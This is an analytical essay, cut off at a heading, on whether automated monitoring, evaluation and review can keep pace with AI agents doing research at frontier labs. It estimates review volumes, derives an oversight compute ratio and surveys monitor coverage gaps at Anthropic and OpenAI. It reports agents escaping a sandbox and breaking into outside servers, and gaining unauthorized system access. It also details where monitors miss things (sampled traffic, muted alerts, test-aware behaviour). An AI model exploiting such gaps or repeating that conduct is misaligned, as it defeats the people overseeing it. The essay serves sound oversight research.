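# Whether automated oversight can keep pace with automated AI research

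## What it would mean for oversight to keep pace

In automated AI research, AI agents do most of the research and engineering for new AI systems. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps with little instruction from a person. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next. The companies that build the most capable models now use such agents for a large part of their work, and the agents produce code and experiments faster than people can read them.

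One reply to this worry is that faster research does no harm as long as AI also does the checking. If monitoring, evaluation and review are all automated and grow with the research, a laboratory that works ten times as fast also checks ten times as fast. The idea is appealing because nobody would have to slow down. Whether it holds depends on quantities such as how much work there is to check, what the checking costs and how often it fails, most of which a laboratory can measure.

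### How much of the research AI already does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four stages: proposing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can take part in any stage, and its role can range from an assistant that suggests hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that handles the whole sequence. A further step is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out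 well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Statements like these are hard to compare without a common scale. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, proposed one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The title refers to O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 occupations in the United States into tasks. That database is too coarse for this purpose, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at a frontier laboratory, some as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. It rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has since adopted the scale, with the labels AL0 to AL5.

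| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The work itself, much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work, and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
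| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course, approve the output |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The step to AL4 is especially important for oversight. At AL2 a person still reviews everything, but at AL4 they see only the request and the finished product unless they look for what happened in between.

Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on that post, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5. Anthropic derived these figures from internal work records, including Slack messages.

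The ratings are therefore the company's own, on a scale whose inventors call their own ratings "quite subjective". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The jump from 1% to 26% may also overstate how much the model's underlying ability grew. When most tasks are already at AL3, a modest improvement in the model can move many of them to AL4 at once.

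METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

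Outsiders can do little to check the figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. More generally, public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define an actor's oversight of AI research as the extent to which the actor understands the research process and exercises informed control over it to produce the desired outputs, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Both understanding and control are required, so an actor who follows the research but can't stop it lacks oversight, as does one who can stop it but doesn't know when to.

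Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which takes expertise to understand the work, and staff time and monitoring tools to act on that understanding. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight that a laboratory actually achieves. A laboratory can fall well short of its capacity, since it may leave good tools unused to save money or out of negligence. Chan and colleagues look at what makes demand rise or fall, but they put no absolute figure on it because people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for safety.

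"Keeping pace" could mean that oversight meets a constant share of the need for review, or that the amount of unchecked work stays constant. Suppose a laboratory's research needs 100 hours of review a week and gets 95. If both figures grow tenfold, oversight still meets 95% of the need, but the gap grows from 5 hours a week to 50. The amount of unchecked work per discovery or per new model stays the same, while the amount per month is ten times as large. Proportional growth makes speed harmless only if the gap was close to zero at the start, or if one cares about the risk in each step of progress rather than the risk in each year.

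Automation could narrow the gap in several ways. Agents leave far better records than people do. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including its actions, their results and usually its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts or answers. Another AI model, called a monitor, can read the agent's actions, reasoning or both and flag what looks wrong. Few human researchers would tolerate constant surveillance, and no employer could staff it, but a laboratory can monitor agents continuously. Chan and colleagues add that automation could free researchers to spend more time on oversight and speed up the development of better checking tools, and that more capable systems might make fewer errors than people.

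They also give reasons to expect a wider gap. Agents produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour, all of which may need review. The results may be harder to follow, for example if they rest on novel mathematics. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that lets an engineer sense when something is wrong. Agents may also make more errors than people, whether because they lack ability, because an attacker has poisoned their training data, or because of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. If progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, because the next model may be a bigger advance than the last.

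Some of the reasons for hope depend on what companies choose to do. Chan and colleagues concede, for instance, that researchers could spend the time they save on making models more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight. Much of what narrows the gap consists of records and tools, which a laboratory can multiply by buying more computing power. More computing power does not directly improve people's understanding, which is involved in much of what widens the gap. Automated checking can therefore supply a good deal of control while human understanding shrinks.

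Whether that is acceptable depends on how far people can trust the checking without following it. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine-level code, while the software still behaves roughly as they intend. Few programmers read what the compiler produces. But programmers came to trust compilers through long use on a narrow, well-specified job. An AI agent's job is open-ended, and unlike a compiler, the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

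### Conduct, models and results

A laboratory that says it has automated its oversight may mean any of three things. Monitoring conduct means watching agents as they work, to catch one that sabotages an experiment or gets around a restriction. Evaluating models means testing what the systems produced by the research can do and whether they tend to deceive or cheat. Reviewing results means checking whether the code works and whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track separate metrics for each.

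The separation matters because success at one activity is little evidence of success at the others. An agent can follow every rule and still report a false result because of a bug it never noticed, and a monitor of its conduct would have nothing to flag. Another agent can deliver flawless code after using a password that nobody gave it, and a reviewer who reads only the code will pass it. Frontier models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so an evaluation can understate how badly a model would behave in real use. Reading the research agents' transcripts more closely would not fix such an evaluation.

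Anthropic shows how far the three can diverge. By the company's count, coverage of conduct is complete on its most-used internal platform, where, Mint reports, an automated monitor checks every action of its research and engineering agents before the agent carries it out. But the review of results is holding up the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside the company.

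### Five conditions

Five things would have to be true for the speed of research to stop mattering. The list is a reconstruction of what the claim requires, and no single author has proposed it in this form.

1. Checking costs a roughly fixed share of research. If research grows a hundredfold, the cost of checking may grow a hundredfold as well, but not much more. Some checks behave this way: a monitor that reads each transcript once has twice the reading to do when there are twice as many transcripts. Others do not. Anthropic wants its monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, and the most thorough way to look for that is to compare transcripts with one another. A thousand transcripts make about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million, so ten times the research brings a hundred times the comparing. A laboratory can group or summarise transcripts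 to avoid most of this work, at the risk of losing the detail that mattered.

2. Checks arrive before anyone builds on the results. Suppose that a check takes a day and that agents start a new experiment every hour on the strength of the previous one. By the time the check exposes an error, about 24 experiments rest on it. If the research runs ten times faster and the check still takes a day, the number is 240. Extra monitors do not help here, because they raise the number of checks a laboratory can do in a day without shortening any one of them. Where the agent's action is irreversible, such as deleting data or attacking an outside system, a late check can only establish what happened.

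3. Monitors catch what matters without burying it in false alarms. Imagine a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a monitor that catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,000 alarms, and roughly one in a thousand is real. A monitor with what looks like an excellent record has then left somebody with nearly the whole job of finding the ten. The laboratory can raise the threshold for an alarm, but it will probably miss some of the ten as a result.

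4. The part left to people does not grow with volume. Anthropic's system for reading transcripts after the fact flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review, according to Mint, and about 50 of the most pressing cases reach a person. That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. With ten times the volume, people would have to read 500 cases a week, or else the same 50, now one in 20,000. The smaller number meets the condition, but it leaves everything to the machines that pick the 50.

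Human attention already appears to be scarce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An agent that stops for a decision is still under human direction, but the waiting gives a company in a hurry a strong motive to let agents stop less often.

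5. Quality holds as the overseen systems improve. A monitor that catches nine attempts at sabotage in ten may catch fewer once the agents are better at covering their tracks, or once their work goes beyond what the monitor can follow. The term for this difference in ability between the overseen system and its overseer is the capability gap. Failure here is hard to notice, because an attempt that the monitor misses raises no alarm, and the laboratory's figures on cost, delay and false alarms can all look healthy in the meantime. Speed also comes back into the argument at this point. A laboratory that develops its systems twice as fast has half the time, between one level of ability and the next, to find out whether its monitors still work. The same progress does yield better monitors, so a great deal depends on which side gains more from it.

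Oversight has to meet all of these conditions at once, and a laboratory can often meet one by doing worse on another. A smaller monitor costs less and runs faster, but it is likely to miss more. Sending fewer cases to people saves their time but relies more on automated sorting. A low false-alarm rate or a low cost is therefore poor evidence that oversight is keeping pace, unless the laboratory also reports what it gave up to achieve it. Oversight may also keep pace better for some of conduct, models and results than for others, so each needs its own figures.

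Researchers disagree about whether oversight can keep pace. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects AI to take over much of the checking. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on the risks of advanced AI, leans the same way but has reservations about how well people could judge safety research produced by AI systems. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, doubts that oversight can keep up, partly because of the volume of work he expects an automated laboratory to produce.

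## Estimating the research output and the compute needed to check it

Lermen supports his doubt by estimating how much text an automated laboratory would write and comparing it with how much people can read. The comparison shows how much of the checking people could do themselves. Whether machines could do it instead depends largely on how much compute the checking needs relative to the research.

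### Lermen's estimate

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) considers a hypothetical laboratory running 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second. Together they write 10 million tokens a second, or a little under a trillion (10^12) a day.

Lermen compares this output with what 1,000 researchers could read if their only job were reading. At 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, they would read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day averaged over seven days. Lermen rounds that to 100 million (10^8) and counts each word as one token, so the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read.

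He then projects the ratio from September 2026 to September 2030. He uses an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continues and the number of agents grows in proportion, their output grows about 116-fold in four years. With the same 1,000 readers, the ratio passes one million.

Lermen calls this conservative because it leaves out better algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If a laboratory also used that whole gain to run more agents, the ratio in 2030 would be about 75 million.

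### Checking the estimate against Anthropic's figures

Lermen's token speed comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, which reported it in 2025 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. NVIDIA presented the figure as a breakthrough in speed for a single user. A data centre serving thousands of agents usually runs each one more slowly, because handling many requests together lets the chips do more work in total.

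Anthropic's figures for August 2026 allow a rough check of Lermen's speed. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If both numbers describe the same agents, each agent made a decision, such as running a command or editing a file, about every 80 seconds. At Lermen's speed, it would have written 80,000 tokens between decisions, about the length of a short novel.

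If a decision instead takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and code, the agents wrote about 32 billion tokens a day, or 12 tokens a second each, and the ratio to Lermen's 1,000 readers is just under 400. At 10,000 tokens per decision, the ratio is just under 4,000. Anthropic has three times as many agents as Lermen assumed, but on either assumption they write less than his 10,000 agents would.

Idle time probably explains part of the difference. Lermen assumes that when one agent waits for a result, the laboratory gives its computing power to another, so his 10,000 agents are all writing at once. Anthropic's 30,000 may include many that were waiting. If they waited 80% of the time, as agents did for human input in the Anthropic study of work sessions described earlier, about 6,000 were writing at once, at roughly 60 tokens a second on the lower assumption. Lermen also assumes that the agents have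 enough computing power for their experiments. Agents and experiments often use the same chips, so a laboratory that runs more experiments may have less capacity left for writing.

The assumed reading speed biases the estimate in the other direction. People can read ordinary prose at 250 words a minute, but few can check code or a proof that fast.

Review time can be estimated in seconds, without counting tokens. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week. One thousand people working 40 hours a week have a total of 144 million seconds, or about 0.6 seconds for each decision. Anthropic would need nearly 16,000 full-time reviewers to give every decision ten seconds.

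Lermen's starting figure is therefore probably too high for Anthropic as it was in August, perhaps by a factor of 25. At his growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, output rises by that much in less than three years. That rate looks reasonable for Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fourfold growth a year is somewhat faster than Lermen's rate, although much of the money pays for serving customers.

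The weaker part of the projection is the assumption that text output grows as fast as computing power. A laboratory can also use new chips for bigger experiments, or for larger models that write no more than the old ones did. In either case, output grows more slowly than computing power, though each token may matter more.

### Does anyone need to read all of it?

Lermen argues that for human reviewers to stay meaningfully informed, an automated overseer has to compress the agents' work by about the same factor of 10,000. This would reduce a 100,000-word book to ten words. His projection for 2030 implies a factor of about one million.

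Requiring people to read all the output is too strict a test of whether they understand the research. The head of a human laboratory doesn't read every notebook and email, and much of what an agent writes is repetition, routine code or an approach it soon gives up. A person could follow the direction of the work from a small selection of decisions and results, if the selection is chosen honestly and includes the important ones.

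Misconduct is hard to catch because nobody knows in advance which passages matter. By Anthropic's figures, its offline (after-the-fact) monitor flags 100,000 transcripts each week. According to Business Today, that is only one or two in every thousand, so the monitor must cover between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week.

Having people read a random sample of those transcripts is a good way to measure common behaviour but a poor way to catch rare acts. If reviewers read 10,000 and agents cheat in one transcript out of every thousand, the reviewers should come across about ten examples and will almost certainly find at least one. But if a single agent sabotages a single run, their chance of reading that transcript is at best 1 in 5,000.

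Automated systems therefore have to read nearly everything. Lermen mentions an arrangement from Google DeepMind's safety agenda in which monitors that need little compute read first and pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. A high volume of output does not by itself make this scheme unworkable, because a laboratory can run more monitors whenever it runs more agents.

### The oversight compute ratio

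The oversight compute ratio is the computing power spent on checking research divided by the computing power spent on doing it. To estimate it, first split the research computing into two parts. One part runs the agents themselves, as they read, reason and write. The other part runs their experiments, such as trial training runs. Call the agents' share *a*, so that the experiments' share is 1 − *a*. Then:

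**ratio = *a* × (sum over monitoring layers of coverage × passes × relative cost) + (1 − *a*) × share of experiments rerun**

- A monitoring layer is one stage of checking by a particular monitor.
- Coverage is the share of the agents' text that the layer reads.
- Passes are the number of times it reads that text.
- Relative cost is what the monitor spends per token it reads, including whatever it writes in reply, divided by what the agent spent per token to produce the text.
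- The share of experiments rerun is a share of the computing power they used. A laboratory that repeats one experiment in twenty but always picks small ones is rerunning much less than 5%.

This example is illustrative, and none of its inputs come from a real laboratory. Agents use 20% of the research computing. A cheap monitor reads everything once, at a tenth of the agents' cost per token. A better monitor, at a fifth of the agents' cost per token, reads the most suspicious 1% of that material 20 times, perhaps with a different question each time. The laboratory also reruns 5% of its experiments.

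| Check | Calculation | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.2 × (1 × 1 × 0.1) | 2.0% |
| Second layer | 0.2 × (0.01 × 20 × 0.2) | 0.8% |
| Rerun experiments | 0.8 × 0.05 | 4.0% |
| Total | | 6.8% |

The formula contains no term for the number of agents or tokens. Suppose the research uses an amount of computing *C* and the agents write *T* tokens. The agents' share of the computing is *aC*, so each token takes *aC*/*T*. A monitor that reads every token once, using a tenth as much computing per token, uses *T* × 0.1 × *aC*/*T* in total. *T* cancels, leaving 0.1 × *aC*, and dividing by *C* gives a ratio of 0.1 × *a*. A laboratory that does a hundred times as much research in the same way therefore needs a hundred times as much computing to check it, which is still 6.8% of the computing used for the research.

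This answers much of Lermen's argument from volume. If the rest of the formula stays the same, the growth from 10,000 to one million in his projection does not change the share of compute that monitors need, though it greatly increases the cost. Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure at the latest quarterly rate. If half of that went to research (an assumption only for scale), checking at 6.8% would cost about $1.4 billion a year. A company that has to spend that much, and more each year, has a strong reason to look for cheaper checks.

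The formula covers monitoring conduct and one way of reviewing results. It leaves out people's time, the storage of records, and tests of finished models, whose cost depends on how many models there are and how thoroughly the laboratory tests them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, warn that keeping and processing a full log of every model call, reasoning step and tool use can become impractically expensive. Their example is a bank, whose records are also spread across several companies. An AI laboratory that runs its own agents on its own platform should find it easier to keep complete records, though it still has to pay for them.

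A high ratio also doesn't prove that oversight is good, since a laboratory can use a lot of compute on monitors that miss important problems. The ratio is more useful for estimating whether a laboratory has enough compute to run a proposed set of checks, and whether it will continue to have enough.

### What would raise the ratio

Each row of the next table changes one thing in the illustrative example and leaves everything else as it was.

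| Change | New ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| The first layer reads everything five times | 14.8% |
| Both monitors cost as much per token as the agents | 28% |
| The laboratory reruns half of its experiments | 42.8% |
| The first layer rereads the whole history at each of 100 steps | 106% |
| An added layer compares every pair among 30,000 agents | about 600 times the research |

A laboratory may want the first layer to read the same text several times, using separate prompts to check for stolen passwords, falsified results and attempts to avoid monitoring. Each extra reading adds two percentage points, which is manageable for a handful of questions but comes to about 100 points for fifty.

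**Costlier monitors.** The example assumes that a monitor much cheaper than the agents is good enough. If it misses too much, the laboratory has to use a stronger one. Reading usually costs less than writing, because a model can process many tokens at once when it reads. Even a monitor built on the same model as the agent may therefore cost less per token, but the saving disappears if the monitor has to reason at length. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Google expects to need increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee its internal agents, which suggests that at least one large company does not expect the relative cost of oversight to stay fixed.

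In the first example, experiments use four times as much compute as agents, so reruns make up more than half of the total even though the laboratory repeats only a twentieth of the work. Reruns will be the main use of compute for anyone who reviews results by repeating them. A laboratory can reduce this compute by rerunning smaller versions of the experiments, but these will miss effects that appear only at full scale.

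The ratio also depends on how research computing is split between agents and experiments, because monitoring uses 14% as much compute as the agents, while reruns use 5% as much as the experiments. If agents came to use half of the research computing instead of a fifth, the ratio in the example would rise to 9.5% with no change in the checks. The ratio is therefore independent of the volume of research only if the laboratory's mix of work stays the same as it grows.

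**Long histories.** An action can look harmless alone but suspicious in light of what came before, so a monitor that checks each action may need the earlier part of the transcript. If it rereads everything at every step of a run with 100 equal steps, it reads 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 steps' worth of text, which is equivalent to reading the finished transcript 50.5 times. Checking then takes more compute than the research. With 1,000 steps, the monitor reads the equivalent of about 500 full transcripts, and checking takes ten times as much compute as the research.

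In practice, a laboratory can lower this ratio considerably by storing the monitor's processing of earlier text and reusing it. If that cuts the compute needed for rereading by 90%, the ratio for 100 steps falls from 106% to about 17%. The laboratory can also give the monitor only a summary of the history, or only the last few steps, though the monitor may then miss a problem that builds up slowly. The agents also have to carry their own history from step to step, which increases the compute used for research and so lowers the ratio somewhat.

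Even so, the ratio now depends on how long the runs are, though not on how many there are. Doubling their length nearly doubles the compute needed for the rereading.

Rereading the full transcript at every step may still take only modest compute at Anthropic, judging by its numbers. Its 50 to 100 million transcripts and 226 million decisions a week work out to only two to five decisions per transcript. Either most runs are short, the company splits long runs into many transcripts, or the two monitoring systems cover different sets of agents. If most runs are short, a full reread at every step takes at most about three passes per transcript on average. That number would rise as agents take on tasks that last for days.

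**Joint checks.** The most expensive change in the table is comparing transcripts pair by pair. Thirty thousand agents make about 450 million pairs. If a monitor compares the full transcripts of every pair, it reads each transcript 29,999 times. At a tenth of the agents' cost per token, this monitoring costs about 600 times as much as the research. The ratio grows with the number of agents, so ten times as many agents would raise it to about 6,000. These figures cover only agents working at the same moment. The 50 million transcripts from a single week make more than a quadrillion pairs.

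No laboratory could do this, so a practical scheme has to choose which agents to compare. Suppose the monitor compares each agent with 20 others that have changed the same files or exchanged messages with it, and reads summaries a hundredth as long as the transcripts. The comparisons then add only 0.4% to the research computing, plus whatever computing is needed to write the summaries. This percentage again doesn't depend on the volume of research, because each agent has 20 comparisons however many agents there are. But the monitor can't detect cooperation between agents with no recorded contact, or anything that the summaries leave out.

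The formula supports the claim that checking can grow with research, but only for checks that look at a fixed amount of material per agent. A laboratory that relies on this claim should identify which of its checks meet this condition, and repeat the calculation when its agents' runs become longer or its monitors change.

### What laboratories have reported

The best-known real figures come from Anthropic. In the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D went to safety work. The share was about 12% for AI R&D carried out by AI itself. Anthropic says it publishes such numbers because compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI R&D (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

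The 6% is close to the 6.8% in the example, but it covers safety work, which Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes as research such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Alignment research tries to make models behave as people intend, and interpretability research studies what happens inside them. A study of how a small model represents deception is safety work, but it doesn't check anything the company's agents did that week. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the 6% to 12% as spending on "safety monitoring", which can obscure this distinction. Other accounts of the same post refer to safety work or safety research.

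The figure also excludes the computing used for safety classifiers, which Anthropic counts separately, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. If work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls the shares conservative for these reasons, and adds that some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

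An oversight compute ratio would exclude safety research that involves no checking and include any checking that Anthropic counts elsewhere, so it could be higher or lower than 6%. A single week is also a small sample, and one large training run could change the shares considerably.

If AI-driven work is part of the total, it used at most about half of Anthropic's AI R&D computing that week, because 12% of the computing for that work cannot be more than 6% of the total. The agents' own share, *a*, was probably smaller, because AI-driven work presumably includes the experiments that agents launch.

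Better records would make it easier to calculate the ratio of monitoring compute to research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job with its type, owner and hours of chip time. Monitoring would be a separate type, and each monitoring job's entry would list the jobs it checks. A laboratory could then divide the hours spent monitoring its research agents by the hours of research. Companies would publish a summary, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it.

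The scheme is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development and may be too coarse to measure oversight. Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown of a company's computing assigns 64% to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research and 4% to safeguard classifiers, which they define as monitors that check for misuse. They think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. An auditor could then still tell whether capabilities research takes 64% of the computing or 20%, but the share used for oversight may be no larger than the error.

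Anthropic's experience with its constitutional classifiers is more informative about the cost of monitoring alone. These are AI models that check Claude's outputs in real time for violations of the company's policies. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the classifiers could add more than 20% to the cost of running the model, and that Anthropic later cut this overhead from 23% to about 1%. It did so by running a light check on all traffic and a compute-heavy analysis on only the small share that the first check flags, like the two layers in the example.

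If monitors of research agents had the same overheads as the classifiers, and agents used 20% of the research computing, monitoring would use 4.6% of the research computing at the earlier figure and 0.2% at the later one. This large reduction is good evidence that monitoring in layers can take little computing. But the classifiers look for violations of known rules, whereas a monitor of research agents also has to recognise sabotage that nobody has described in advance, which may require following a long piece of work. The overhead also doesn't measure how many violations the light check misses.

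In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date, to be used over four years, to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Lermen recounts that the plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and scale it up with vast amounts of compute. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on his departure that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported the same month that the team had never received the 20%.

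The pledge was for alignment research, so even keeping it in full would not have shown how much of OpenAI's own research anyone checked. It also promised a fixed amount of compute. You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year. If its compute grew at the same rate, one fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would be about 0.25% of what it has in mid-2027. To keep pace with research, a commitment has to be a share of the compute the company uses in each period.

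## Covering every research agent, and how late the checks arrive

A laboratory with enough computing power to monitor its agents still has to connect the monitors to every system where they work. It also has to find problems early enough to act on them.

### How the layers work together

An online monitor checks an action before the agent carries it out and can block it. It is mainly used to prevent irreversible harm. The agent has to wait for the decision, so the monitor has only seconds to make it, and it can't use the action's results as evidence.

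An offline monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. It has more time and can see the consequences, so it is better suited to catching problems that build up over many steps, each harmless by itself. It cannot prevent the actions it reads about, but its warnings let the laboratory stop the agent, repair what damage it can and search other transcripts for the same behaviour.

When a monitor flags something, the laboratory escalates the case to a stronger monitor and, if it still looks suspicious, to a person. The stages in between discard false alarms and collect evidence, because stronger monitors cost more and people have little time.

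OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving people or acting without permission. The lightest layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI accepts some false alarms from the probes to miss fewer real problems. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, which helps it learn what they miss.

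Next, a reviewer model examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent looks into the wider context and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network records before anyone receives an alert, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison of the three companies.

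Checking every action before it happens slows the research, and the proportional slowdown grows as agents get faster. If an agent needs 90 seconds for each action and a check adds five, the check lengthens the work by about 6%. If the agent becomes ten times faster and the check still takes five seconds, each step takes 14 seconds instead of 95, so the research speeds up by a factor of only 6.8. An agent a hundred times faster would speed it up only 16-fold. The faster the agents become, the more a laboratory gains by dropping the check. Wrongly blocked actions add further delay, since the agent must then find another way or wait for a person.

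A laboratory can compromise by blocking only actions that it could not reverse and reading the rest later. This works if someone has correctly identified the irreversible actions. Running an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach, also reduces the harm it can do before a monitor reads its transcript. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring.

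### Coverage at Anthropic

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, the online monitor usually checks an action within seconds, according to Mint. Anthropic says the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 (0.002%) in August 2026. With more than a billion decisions that month, it must have blocked at least 21,000, or nearly 700 a day. The rate doesn't measure how well the monitor works, because it would be low whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed most of what they did wrong.

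People see very little of the activity directly. At the flag rate Business Today reports, the offline monitor covers 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. About 50 of them, or one in every one to two million, reach a person.

The automated stages rank those 50 cases as the most pressing, so they should be far more informative than 50 chosen at random. But if more than 50 transcripts in a week need human review, some will go unseen however well the stages rank them. At this volume, one serious case in every million transcripts would fill the list.

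The complete coverage applies to one platform. Diario TI summarises a risk report that Anthropic published in August, with data up to 15 July, which describes automated review of internal transcripts after the fact. The company said that most high-risk internal use took place on monitored systems, but gave no percentages. For part of the traffic, it reviewed a sample of only 0.2%. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems without permission. At that rate, an incident would have to span nearly 350 transcripts for the sample to have an even chance of including one of them.

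Anthropic has changed how it oversees its agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes a system that read sessions only after they ended, with people reviewing roughly thirty summaries a week. By August, the company had an online monitor on its main platform and was sending about 50 cases a week to people. Diario TI reports that in October it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This reduces what an agent can do in those evaluations before anyone notices.

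METR, the non-profit that also assessed the speed of Anthropic's research, reviewed the August risk report that month. It found that coverage was reduced in some areas and that some human reviews ran days late. METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards. If that is right, the same monitoring would provide less protection with more capable models. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators to track its oversight figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could also check which systems the figures leave out.

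### Coverage at OpenAI

OpenAI's earlier system covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security. A frontier reasoning model monitored the traffic, and its review arrived about 30 minutes later.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found that about 10% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July, Diario TI reports. OpenAI's published figure of 99.9% coverage would mean missing only 0.1%, but it may describe a different period and could have been correct when published. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults. Software changes can break coverage without anyone noticing, so a laboratory needs to measure it repeatedly and ask outsiders to test it.

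Despite high coverage of coding agents, monitoring had a larger gap outside the coding traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on the new system.

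OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. For models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, the monitoring now covers every evaluation, every environment with tools and every run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). It also covers all internal Codex traffic. NDTV Profit reports that for frontier training and Codex, the reviewer model checks the work at the end of each turn (everything an agent does in response to one request) and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this work.

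Human response has not expanded as far as monitoring. According to Diario TI, people receive alerts outside frontier training only during business hours, and OpenAI has switched off these alerts for internal Codex traffic. A monitor can therefore read everything a coding agent does and flag a problem without alerting anyone at OpenAI.

### Measuring delay in actions

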